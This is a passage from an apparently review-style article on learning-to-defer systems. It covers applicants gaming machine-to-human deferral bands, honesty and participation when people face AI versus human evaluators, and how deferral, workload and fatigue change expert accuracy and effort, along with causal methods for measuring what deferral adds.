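The expert now sees 25% of applicants, and 60% of those have moved up from below the band. Half of the people the decision-maker designed the band for have moved above it. The expert's workload has grown by a quarter, but the mix of applicants in the band has changed much more, which affects any forecast of the policy's results based on old records.

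The outcome depends heavily on how lenient the expert is:

| Expert accepts | Share of applicants deferred | Share of deferred cases from below the band |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | none |
| 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 60% | 25% | 60% |
| 90% | 40% | 56% |

If the expert accepts half of the cases, the deferred share is the 20% that the decision-maker expected, so her coverage figures look normal even though five in eight deferred applicants gamed their way into the band. If the expert accepts only 10%, everyone who starts at 0.35 or above goes straight to 0.6, and no cases reach the expert. Alkarmi and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which an undecided application has no chance of being accepted.

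These numbers depend on applicants knowing the expert's acceptance rate and on her treating everyone in the band alike. A real applicant would probably have to guess that rate.

### An expert who sees through gaming

A loan officer might notice that an applicant opened his third credit account last week. Suppose she recognizes and refuses everyone who moved up from below the band, while still accepting 60% of the others. Nobody then gains by moving into the band, but applicants who start between 0.35 and 0.4 can still reach 0.6 for less than 1, so they game the machine instead. The deferred share falls to 10%, and the machine accepts 55% of applicants, up from 50% when the expert was easy to fool.

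Even an expert who never makes a mistake can therefore prevent errors only in the cases she sees. To stop people from jumping over the band, the decision-maker would have to move the machine's threshold to 0.65, which no one who starts below 0.4 can reach. People who start between 0.6 and 0.65 used to be accepted without moving, but would then have to move up to 0.65.

If the expert catches only some of the people who move into the band, moving there can still be worthwhile. When she catches half, a mover has a 30% chance of acceptance, and people who start above 0.325 still move up to 0.4. Once she catches more than two thirds, anyone close enough to reach 0.6 prefers to go there instead.

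A penalty makes each catch a stronger deterrent, as in the audit model of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti. Without one, the expert has to catch every mover to make the band worthless to them. If she could impose a further loss worth 3, catching one in six would be enough. Such a penalty is reasonable for someone who has lied, but it is hard to justify for someone who has opened a credit account.

### Making the second route harder to game

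A review can also require effort from the applicant. In *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), the decision-maker can accept an applicant, reject him or offer to accept him if he completes extra steps. The model assumes that these steps are on average no harder for profitable applicants than for unprofitable ones. If they are easier for profitable applicants, the offer separates the two groups. In the example with the band, if preparing for an interview with the expert took an unqualified applicant effort worth 0.5, reaching the band would be worth only 0.1 to him, and he would move at most 0.025 to get there instead of 0.15.

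Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study a second route for job applicants who differ in how well they can inflate reports such as cover letters. The employer can see credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from these reports. They assume that, among applicants with the same credentials, skill at inflating reports is unrelated to quality. They prove that as this skill becomes more unequal, the best policy approaches hiring on credentials alone.

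Until then, a two-track policy captures nearly all of the remaining benefit. The employer admits people with strong credentials without a report, and lets some of those just below the cutoff qualify with a report that meets a high standard. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody finds it worthwhile to inflate a report by more than 30 points and that the employer wants a true quality of at least 50. Requiring a reported score of 80 keeps out everyone below 50, even those most skilled at inflating reports. It also keeps out most people just above 50, so the second track admits few applicants.

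Qian and Yu's result suggests that the entry requirement for a second route should be strict enough to stop the most skilled gamer, not just the average one, although they don't compare human review with machine review. The benefit shrinks as skills become more unequal, and doubling the spread in skills roughly halves it.

A second stage can also make gaming easier. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) shows that people who face several tests in a row can change their features between tests, which it calls a zig-zag strategy. Say an applicant has £5,000 in savings and £5,000 of debt. The machine requires debts below £1,000, and a month later the loan officer requires savings of at least £4,000. The applicant can't meet both requirements on the same day, but he can use his savings to pay off the debt before the machine checks it, then borrow the money again before he sees the officer. A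 lender could prevent this by having the machine and the officer check records from the same day.

### Abstention that keeps people where they are

A person may also keep what he already has when the machine abstains. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of levels, where higher levels have harder tests and larger rewards. In each round, a person takes the test for his level. He moves up a level if he passes and down a level if he fails. If the machine abstains, he stays at his level and collects the same reward again.

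The person being judged can raise his test score by improving his skill or, with less effort per point, by gaming the test. Only a fraction *γ* of his skill carries over to the next round. (This *γ* is different from the one in the earlier model, which measured the effort of moving.) The machine converts his score into a probability *η* that he meets the standard for his level. It then abstains with probability 4*η*(1 − *η*). At *η* = 0.5 it always abstains. At *η* = 0.9 he has a 58% chance of promotion, a 6% chance of demotion and a 36% chance of staying where he is.

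In a single round, gaming is always the better choice because it costs less than honest improvement. Over many rounds, improvement can cost less because some of the skill remains. In a simplified calculation with the costs from Huang and colleagues' simulations, improvement costs 0.80 per point, gaming costs 0.75, and nine tenths of a person's skill survives each round. Two people start with no skill, and both want a score of 3 in every round. The first round costs the honest one 2.40 and the gamer 2.25. After that, the honest one only has to replace the 0.3 points that have faded, at a cost of 0.24 a round, while the gamer's cost stays at 2.25.

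Huang and colleagues compare a person who never games with one who never improves. Both otherwise do whatever benefits them most in the current round. The honest person spends most of his time near the top if a beginner has a reason to try at the first level, each level requires more skill than the one below, and the steps are small enough that effort remains worthwhile after some skill has faded. The gamer spends most of his time near the highest level at which someone without skill still finds gaming worthwhile, and his real skill falls to zero.

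Honest effort also leaves people better off in the long run if the steps between levels are small enough. This can fail if gaming takes much less effort than improvement or the rewards are very large. Any such ladder can encourage only a limited amount of skill, because people with more skill lose more of it each round. If the top level is too easy, people with no skill can reach it by gaming.

In the simulations, gaming took only about 6% less effort than improvement, a much smaller advantage than cheating often has. When people improved in fewer than about a tenth of the rounds, the machine was less accurate than when they never improved, because their occasional progress let them cheat at more levels. When Huang and colleagues trained a learning algorithm to find the best long-run behavior, it could still choose more improvement than gaming, but their theorems don't cover people who plan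 ahead.

Changing how readily the machine abstained had only mild effects in the simulations, so most of the incentive probably comes from the repeated tests and the lasting value of skill. No one reviews the undecided cases. A lender using this idea could keep existing customers at their current credit limit when the machine is unsure, but new applicants have no current limit to keep.

### Who chooses the machine?

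Data on real people come mostly from hiring, and from choices that employers or researchers offered openly, so they show what people prefer more clearly than how they would game a deferral band. In the largest experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), 67,056 applications were eligible and 53,660 went directly to one interviewer or the other, which leaves about 13,400 with a choice.

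Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI to interview them. Those who did scored significantly lower on tests of language and analytical skill than those who picked a person. This fits the idea that people choose the interviewer with whom they expect to do best, but positive attitudes toward AI also predicted the choice, so weaker applicants may not have been acting strategically. All applicants knew that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision, and they might have chosen differently if the AI had made the decision too.

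American attitudes look quite different. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. The respondents were considering a hypothetical employer, while the applicants in the Philippines were already trying to get a particular job.

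Employers can also learn about applicants from which interviewer they choose. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built on data from the same experiment. If firms ignore the choice, applicants gain from having it and firms make worse hires. If firms take it into account and applicants don't know, firms and strong applicants gain while weak applicants lose. When both sides understand what firms can infer from the choice, firms and strong applicants still gain slightly, and weak applicants remain worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

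The same could happen to a lender that let people ask for a loan officer. If strong applicants asked more often, the lender could treat the request as a good sign, which would hurt applicants who left their application with the machine. Applicants would then have a reason to ask for the officer even if they expected no benefit from the meeting itself.

### Honesty in front of a person

People who mean to cheat seem to prefer dealing with machines. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) had people toss a coin ten times in private, so that nobody could catch a lie, and paid them about two dollars for each success they reported. People cheated on an estimated 7.6% of the tosses they could have lied about when they reported to a person over Skype, and 23.4% when they filled in an online form. They cheated nearly as much with an automated voice system as with the form,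 although the system used recordings of the experimenters' own voices.

In a second experiment, participants first reported a set of tosses under identical conditions and then chose between the call and the form for another set. About half chose each. Participants were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they had claimed in the first set. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could offer such a choice and audit the people who avoid a human, though an applicant who knew about the audits could choose the call.

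The difference may disappear when lies can be found out. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, used a similar task with random checks and a substantial fine. When participants knew how the checks worked, they cheated about as much under a machine as under a person. When the rules for the checks were vague, they cheated more under the machine, and more of them either told the truth or claimed the maximum. A lender who keeps her machine's checks secret may therefore get larger lies than one who explains them. Both studies cover only false reports, not real changes such as opening a credit account.

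People also change how they present themselves. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) describes research in which people who expected an AI to assess them tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive, because they believed an AI would value this. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, the research included twelve studies with 13,342 participants, and some of the data came from real job applications. An applicant who expects a machine to assess him may therefore tailor his application to it. If the machine then passes the application to a human expert, the expert reads a self-description written for the machine.

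### Staying away

Some people respond by not applying. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024), people can respond to a classifier only by choosing whether to take part, which determines whom the decision-maker judges. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* tested a similar response in a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that an AI would do the matching than among those told that people would do it or told nothing about it.

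Adding a human brings back only some of the people who stay away. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, had 1,191 people in Britain write short job applications and decide whether to enter them. The best of four applications won £16, and anyone who stayed out got £4 for certain. Each participant made this decision for four kinds of evaluation:

| Who gives the score | Men who applied | Women who applied |
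|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| A person who has seen the AI's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| The AI after seeing a person's score | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| The AI alone | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Both men and women applied significantly less often when the AI judged alone than when a person did. Women, but not men, also applied significantly less often when the AI judged with a person's advice. The drops are small, and they came mainly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. The AI scored women in that group higher than any other group, but only 19% of them applied when it judged alone, compared with 23% when a person did. An institution that lets the machine decide may therefore lose some of the people the machine would have rated most highly. Irlenbusch and colleagues had the second evaluator look at every application, so they didn't test a policy that sends only some applications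 to a second evaluator.

### Appeals

An appeal differs from a deferral in that the applicant, not the machine, decides whether a person looks at the case. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, two studies found that applicants reacted better to an organization when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejections.

The option to appeal may also change what people do before they are judged. In the earlier example without the band, the machine accepts everyone from 0.6 upward and rejects everyone else, so people who start between 0.35 and 0.6 move up to 0.6. Suppose anyone who is refused can appeal to an expert, at a cost of 0.1 and with a 30% chance of success. A refusal is then worth 0.2 instead of 0, so only people who start at 0.4 or above still game the machine. This cuts gaming by a fifth, but everyone below 0.4 appeals, so the expert has to review 40% of all applicants.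 If she accepted half of the qualified people who appealed and only one in twenty of the others, the cost of 0.1 would deter unqualified people from appealing.

*School Choice with Appeals* (2026) found a change of this kind in an experiment on assigning students to schools. One of the methods it tested, Immediate Acceptance, gives each school's places first to the students who ranked it first. A student who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find his second choice already full, so he has a reason to rank a safer school first. Adding an appeal stage reduced this problem and left students substantially better off. Participants used their appeals sensibly, though not perfectly, and targeted them less well when success wasn't guaranteed. A lender who adds appeals should likewise expect the first round of applications to change as well as the final decisions, although the experiment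 didn't involve a machine passing cases to a human.

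## Do experts decide differently when a machine hands them cases?

Applicants can change which cases reach a loan officer by aiming for the deferral band or avoiding it. The officer may also decide a case differently because a machine passed it to her. Most deferral methods don't account for this, because they model her using decisions she made before the machine was introduced.

### Where the fixed expert enters the loss

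Mozannar and Sontag train their system on old cases, each with its features *x*, its true label *y* and the expert's recorded answer *m*. With *f* for the machine and *g* for the deferral policy, as before, the loss that the system should minimize is

*L*(*f*, *g*) = E[**1**(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*) · **1**(*g*(*x*) = 0) + **1**(*m* ≠ *y*) · **1**(*g*(*x*) = 1)],

where **1**(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The first term counts the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. The policy *g* determines which of her old answers count, but it can't change any of them. The fixed-expert assumption is that she would give the same answers, with the same probabilities, under any *g*.

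This loss is hard to minimize directly, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother substitute that treats "defer" as one more label. A lender's system would have three labels: repay, default and defer. Each old case raises the score of its true label, and also that of "defer" if the officer got the case right. The system later defers a case when "defer" scores highest. An officer's correct answer from years ago, on a file that came between two easy ones, therefore counts as evidence that she will be right when a similar file arrives in a pile of hard ones.

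Suppose the machine is right 75% of the time on one kind of application, and the officer's old answers were right 80% of the time. The policy passes these applications to her, which should raise accuracy on them by five percentage points. If she is right only 70% of the time when the machine hands them to her, accuracy falls by five points instead.

A fall in an expert's average accuracy doesn't disprove the assumption that she decides each case as she did before. If she gets 95% of easy cases right and 70% of hard ones, a machine that keeps the easy cases will lower her average to 70%. The loss accounts for this change in the mix because it compares her with the machine on each kind of case. It becomes inaccurate when she would decide the same case differently, perhaps because her attention, effort or skill has changed.

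### Telling the expert that the machine deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) seems to be the first direct test of the assumption. The task was to say whether photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A machine scored each picture and passed those in a middle range, about 1% of the total, to humans. It was correct on 97.8% of the pictures it kept but only 57.7% of those it handed over.

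In the study, 198 people each judged 80 deferred pictures, 20 under each of four messages. The researchers chose the pictures so that the machine's guess was right for exactly half.

| Message with the picture | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The machine deferred | 61.9% |
| The machine's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) Each picture appeared under different messages for different people, so the mix of cases can't explain the differences. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who learned of the deferral expected a hard picture and concentrated more. They didn't record how long anyone took, so this explanation remains a guess.

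The evidence on why the prediction did harm is better. Without any message, participants agreed with the machine on about 70% of the pictures it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so the prediction could change more answers when it was wrong. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on the pictures the machine got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. People were also more likely to follow the machine when unsure of their own answer.

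The machine in this experiment was right on only half of the cases it deferred, and showing its prediction might do less harm where the machine is more accurate on such cases. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the results to hold for every task or level of expertise, although announcing the deferral also helped two experts who work with these pictures. Every participant knew that an AI was involved, so the experiment compares ways of presenting a deferred case and doesn't show how the same people would have judged the pictures without a machine.

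### When most of the cases look alike

Patrick Hemmer and colleagues (2023) compared how people worked on cases a machine had deferred to them and on randomly chosen cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who got the deferred cases could be more satisfied and more confident in their ability to do the task (self-efficacy). *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, reports that their performance also improved, whether or not they knew a machine was delegating to them. The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that people judged differently, since a machine can also improve their results by sending them the cases that suit them.

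The deferred cases may also include too many of one kind. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods for deferring cases. Selective Prediction defers when the machine has little confidence in its answer, Compare Confidence weighs that confidence against a separate model of human error, and Realizable Surrogate trains the machine and the deferral policy together. In one collection of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the machine was set to decide 90% of cases, the methods deferred about 10% of all images but between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax.

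Even so, a rare class won't necessarily make up most of the deferred images. If collapsed lungs were as rare among the new images as in the training data, they would make up only about one in seven of the deferred ones. To get a more lopsided mix, Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of a class that stayed common in the test data. With photographs of galaxies, this raised the class's share of the deferred images from about half to 90% under two of the methods, and to 67% under Compare Confidence. A lender might have the same problem if her records came from years with few defaults and a recession then caused many.

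The researchers then had 226 people each classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants read in the instructions that an AI had passed these images to a human, and they got no feedback on their answers during the task. One group saw equal numbers of both kinds, and in the other two groups one kind made up 90% of the images. The images for all three groups came from the same two pools, so only the proportions differed.

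| Smooth galaxies in the pile | Right about smooth ones | Right about the others | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |

In both lopsided groups, people did worse on the more common kind of galaxy. That kind made up 135 of their 150 images, so their overall accuracy was about ten points lower than the balanced group's. But if both kinds count equally, the three groups' accuracy is similar, at 72%, 75% and 74%. People in the lopsided groups could still tell the galaxies apart about as well, but their answers had moved toward an even split. The figures imply that when 90% of the galaxies were smooth, participants called only about 57% of them smooth, compared with about 67% if they had judged each kind as accurately as the balanced group did.

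### Why people doubted the common answer

Pesenti and colleagues considered two explanations from psychology. One is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. For example, airport screeners overlook more weapons when almost every bag is harmless, and mammogram readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare. This effect would have made people worse at the rare kind of galaxy, but they were worse at the common kind.

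The test-taker's effect is a better explanation. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row may doubt the sixth "B" because she expects the right answers to be spread around. Participants in the galaxy study may likewise have expected a fairly even mix and changed some correct answers to get one. They had seen six examples of each kind beforehand, which could have encouraged that expectation. Accuracy didn't change during the task, so neither tiredness nor a slow start explains the result.

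To test the explanation further, Pesenti and colleagues looked at when people switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, but not in the balanced one, a switch was more likely to be wrong if it followed a longer run of identical answers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same pattern would appear even if people judged every image on its own. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, a long run of identical answers is usually a run of "smooth", so the switch that ends it is usually to "not smooth". That answer is wrong most of the time because so few galaxies aren't smooth. After a short run, the switch is often back to "smooth", which is usually right. The shift toward an even split is better evidence for the test-taker's effect, but Pesenti and colleagues don't consider the question settled.

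If false expectations are the cause, telling experts what kinds of case the machine tends to defer could be enough to fix the problem. Pesenti and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. A radiologist already knows that most patients don't have a collapsed lung, so she may be less likely to expect an even split and more susceptible to the prevalence effect.

### Will the expert still make an effort?

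An expert may also choose to work less hard when a machine shares the job. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where someone must pick one of several projects. The machine has probability *E* of finding out which project is best for the decision-maker. The human has probability *e* of finding out what the projects are worth, and she can raise *e* by working harder.

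Suppose effort *e* lowers her payoff by *e*²/2, her own favorite project is worth 1 to her, and the decision-maker's favorite is worth *β*, which is at most 1. If the machine has the final say, her research matters only when the machine has found nothing. Her expected payoff is then *Eβ* + (1 − *E*)*e* − *e*²/2, which is highest at *e* = 1 − *E*. If she has the final say, her research also lets her replace the machine's choice with her own favorite, so she chooses *e* = 1 − *βE*. With *E* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, her effort is 0.4 when the machine has the final say and 0.7 when she does.

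A better machine can therefore make the decision-maker worse off. Suppose she and the expert want the same project, and the machine has the final say. The chance that the machine or the expert finds the right project is *E* + (1 − *E*)², where *E* is the machine's reliability. This chance is 100% with no machine, falls to 75% when *E* is one half, and returns to 100% only when the machine is perfect. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may do better with a less reliable machine than it could have had, or even with one whose choices the expert dislikes, because the expert will work harder to avoid them.

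In the model, though, the human chooses her effort before she knows whether the machine will decide. This fits a driver who must stay alert in a partly self-driving truck, but not a loan officer who opens a file only after the machine has passed it to her. The loan officer knows that her work will count, so in the same example she would choose the maximum effort, however good the machine was. The model is theoretical and includes no data on how much effort people actually make.

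Paying people to correct a machine's mistakes raises a similar difficulty. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers a machine that is wrong with probability *p* and a human who corrects its mistakes with probability *q*(*e*), where *e* is her effort, so the final accuracy is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). If she earns a bonus for each correct result, a little more effort raises her chance of the bonus by an amount proportional to *p*, so when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the bonus must be ten times as large to get the same effort. The paper proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping her working grows without limit as the machine approaches perfection. Deferral should avoid much of this problem, because a machine that is nearly always right overall may still be wrong about half of the cases it passes on.

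An expert who can see the machine's answer can also save effort by accepting it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that this can be rational even for someone who would do better alone. If a loan officer is right 85% of the time and the machine 80%, and a correct decision is worth £10 to her, working through the file herself gains her 50p on average. She will accept the machine's answer if she would rather give up the 50p than do the work. The paper proposes a bonus for deciding independently, but a lender could also hide the machine's answer from her.

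### An experiment with fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how much effort people put in. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements were true. Next to each statement they saw an estimate of the probability that it was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, then a leading model, and the researchers had adjusted them to match how often such statements were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could search the internet.

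People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance, so they worked hardest on the cases that a sensible policy would defer to them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort on other cases only slightly affected the quality of people's own information. Overconfidence mattered more, because participants gave too much weight to their own opinions when the machine's probability was below 33% or above 69%, where they would have done better by copying it. Between those values they did better than the machine, and when its probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

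From these results the researchers predicted how accurate other policies would be:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the machine's help | 67.3% |
| The machine decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the machine's probability | 73.5% |
| The machine defers uncertain cases without showing its probability | 74.8% |
| The machine defers uncertain cases and shows its probability | 75.1% |

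A second experiment with new participants tested five policies, including all of these except the fully automatic one. Every result was within 1.6 points of the predicted value. Showing the machine's probability on deferred cases made no detectable difference, whereas showing the machine's prediction did harm in the Serengeti study. The fact-checkers saw a probability fairly close to 50% instead of a plain yes or no, which may have given them less reason to follow the machine when it was wrong.

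In these predictions, people's accuracy can depend on which cases the machine keeps. When people decided every case unaided, they knew that 65% of the statements were true, and their predicted accuracy was 67%. When the machine kept the cases it was confident about, they knew that 57% of the rest were true, and their predicted accuracy fell to 64%. Knowing the share of true statements helps less when that share is closer to half. Agarwal and colleagues point out that earlier methods for dividing cases between people and machines leave out this change in beliefs. Unlike the people who classified galaxies, these participants knew the share in each set of cases, and the predictions were close to their actual accuracy.

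Deferring cases to people adds less accuracy when the machine is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still defer some statements but would be barely more accurate than full automation. Specialists who have information the machine lacks could still add more than the members of the public in this study.

### Fatigue and workload

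Attention also declines with the number of cases. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual number. Their method assumes that an expert first warms up and then tires. After the warm-up, her accuracy once she has decided *n* cases is

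*w*(*n*) = *w*_base + (*w*_peak − *w*_base)/(1 + exp[*k*(*n* − *n*₀)]),

where *w*_peak and *w*_base are her best and worst accuracy, *k* sets how suddenly she declines, and *n*₀ is the number of cases at which she is halfway down. In one of their examples, applied to a session of 100 images, the expert starts at 90% and gets close to 100% after five cases. She is down to about 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60.

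Each deferral then makes the expert less accurate on later cases. Suppose an officer is right 90% of the time on the first application she reads and 70% on the second. The machine has an 85% chance of being right about the first application and 60% about the second. A policy that defers whenever the officer is more likely to be right about the current application will defer both, for an average of 1.6 correct decisions. If the machine decides the first application and leaves the officer fresh for the second, the average is 1.75. Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, to find policies that account for this effect on later cases while keeping the number of deferrals within set limits.

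They tested the method on four collections of images. Averaged over all levels of coverage, accuracy was between 0.9 and 3 percentage points higher than with the best rival method, and 4 to 5 points higher in a test with experts who tired quickly. But the experts were all simulated and followed the kind of curve that the method assumes. One test used a published curve for real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but a program still supplied the answers. The simulation also assumes that every deferred case is equally tiring, that the expert doesn't recover until the next session, and that all images are equally hard for her.

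### Drift over time

An expert's accuracy may also rise and fall in ways that no fixed curve describes. Mou and colleagues replace the single distribution of her answers with one for each point in time. The ideal policy still compares her with the machine, but uses her chance of being right at that moment. One version of their method learns a separate deferral rule for each step of a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries forward information from earlier steps, including whether the expert got her last deferred case right.

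In this model, the expert's accuracy depends on the time, regardless of how many cases she has received. Sending her fewer cases doesn't keep her accuracy from falling, whereas in the model of Zhang and colleagues it does. The policy only has to adjust to changes in her accuracy, because it doesn't cause them.

Mou and colleagues compared the recurrent version with a standard method that ignores time:

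| Task | Source of the expert's pattern | Standard method | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | three real annotators | 90.4% to 93.9% | 93.7% to 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | study of tired radiology residents | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | the same study | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech | invented curves | 90.7% to 93.0% | 92.1% to 93.9% |

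The X-ray figures measure how well the system separates patients with a finding from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts in these tests were also simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the drift in the X-ray tests to make the methods easier to tell apart.

They also replayed 200 actual answers from each of the three annotators. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. This is the closest either method comes to a test on real people. It shows that a policy can use real changes in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether deferral would have changed the annotators' answers, because no machine chose the images they labeled.

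Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points on the everyday images. Feedback mattered more when she departed from the pattern, but the system gets it only for cases it defers. If the system stops deferring because she seems tired, it gets no feedback to show that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a few cases to check. They also warn that an employer could use the same records to monitor individual workers.

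Skill changes more slowly than attention, and there is much less evidence about it. One of the simulated hate-speech experts improves with practice, and accounting for this raised accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%. The real people who classified galaxies didn't improve over 150 images, but they never learned which of their answers were wrong. A single online session can't show whether a doctor who spent a year seeing only the hard cases a machine passed to her would get better at them or forget what ordinary cases look like.

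## Why can a deferral policy have a different effect from the one predicted?

A lender who wants a machine to pass some loan applications to an officer will usually forecast the result from old records, by counting how often the machine would have been right about the cases it keeps and how often the officer was right about the rest. This forecast assumes that applicants will keep submitting the same features and that the officer will keep deciding as before. Palomba and colleagues offer a more careful way to measure what deferral adds, but they leave the effect of deferral on behavior to future work, naming strategic classification as an example.

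### What the expert adds

Their method uses potential outcomes, an idea from research on medical treatments and public policy. Every case has two. *T*(1) is 1 if the expert would get the case right and 0 if she wouldn't, and *T*(0) is the same for the machine. The effect of deferring the case is *T*(1) − *T*(0), which is 1 if the expert corrects the machine's mistake, −1 if she makes one that the machine would have avoided, and 0 otherwise. The developers of a deferring system can often see both outcomes for a case the expert decides, because they can run the machine on it too, whereas a doctor sees only one outcome for each patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't.

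The average effect on deferred cases is

τ_ATD = E[*T*(1) − *T*(0) | *g*(*x*) = 1].

If the officer gets 170 of 200 deferred applications right and the machine would have got 140, deferral raises accuracy on those applications by 15 percentage points. If they are a fifth of all applications, deferral makes the whole system 3 points more accurate than the machine alone.

Palomba and colleagues estimated this effect for seven deferral methods on five datasets. The table shows the best method for each dataset when the researchers aimed for 80% coverage:

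| Data | Machine alone | With deferral | Effect on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | 68.9% | 77.1% | 39.6 points |
| Everyday images | 93.9% | 97.8% | 20.0 points |
| Hate speech | 87.8% | 92.3% | 23.2 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.2% | 87.0% | 20.9 points |
| Galaxies | 84.3% | 85.6% | 6.8 points |

The effect for galaxies could be due to chance. People classified only 74% of the galaxies correctly, so deferring 40% or more of them made the system less accurate than the machine alone.

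A large effect doesn't necessarily mean the system is good. On the X-rays, one method had an effect of 89 points, but its machine alone was right only 51% of the time, and the whole system only 63%.

The researchers also compared male and female X-ray patients. At 80% coverage, deferral improved accuracy on the deferred images by 26 points for men and 14.5 points for women. They conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones, because only the result for men is statistically significant. But their test is very strict, since it corrects for 665 comparisons, and a non-significant result doesn't show that women gained nothing. Judging by the reported p-values, the difference between men and women could itself be due to chance. At 50% coverage, the improvement was 15 points for men and 13 for women.

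Nobody in these tests could respond to the policy. In the four real datasets, people had labeled the cases without a machine choosing which ones they saw. The results are therefore forecasts that assume people's behavior would not change under the policy.

### What would people have submitted without the policy?

In a running system, the method compares the expert and the machine on the features that people submit under the policy. As an invented example, suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications and lets the machine decide them all. The machine gets 855 of 900 clear cases and 60 of 100 borderline ones right, so its accuracy is 91.5%. The lender then starts sending borderline cases to an officer. A hundred unqualified applicants, all of whom the machine used to reject, change their features to look borderline because the officer might approve them. The officer now receives 200 applications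 and gets 160 right. The machine gets 755 of the other 800 right, so overall accuracy is still 91.5%.

The average effect on deferred cases still looks excellent. If the machine would have got 110 of the 200 right as submitted, the officer adds 25 points on those cases, or 5 points overall. The lender would therefore lose accuracy if she took the officer away while those 200 applications were waiting. But she can't use this effect to judge whether introducing deferral was worthwhile, because without deferral half of those applications would have looked different and the machine would have rejected them.

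This problem can't arise with galaxies, but it might with hate speech, because people can reword a post once they learn what human reviewers let through.

### Comparing cases at the cutoff

Sometimes the machine's answers on deferred cases are missing, for example because the system's owner won't show them to an outside auditor. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. If *T* is 1 when the system's decision is right, *K* is the reject score and κ is the cutoff, the effect at the cutoff is

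τ_RD = lim(*k*↓κ) E[*T* | *K* = *k*] − lim(*k*↑κ) E[*T* | *K* = *k*].

The first term is the expert's accuracy just above the cutoff, and the second is the machine's accuracy just below it. The comparison is fair if the accuracy of each would change smoothly with the reject score (the continuity assumption), so that cases just above and just below the cutoff are alike apart from who decides them.

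The same method works for a hospital that gives some of its doctors' cases to a machine and never learns what the doctors would have said about them. At the cutoff, the effect of giving a case to the machine is −τ_RD.

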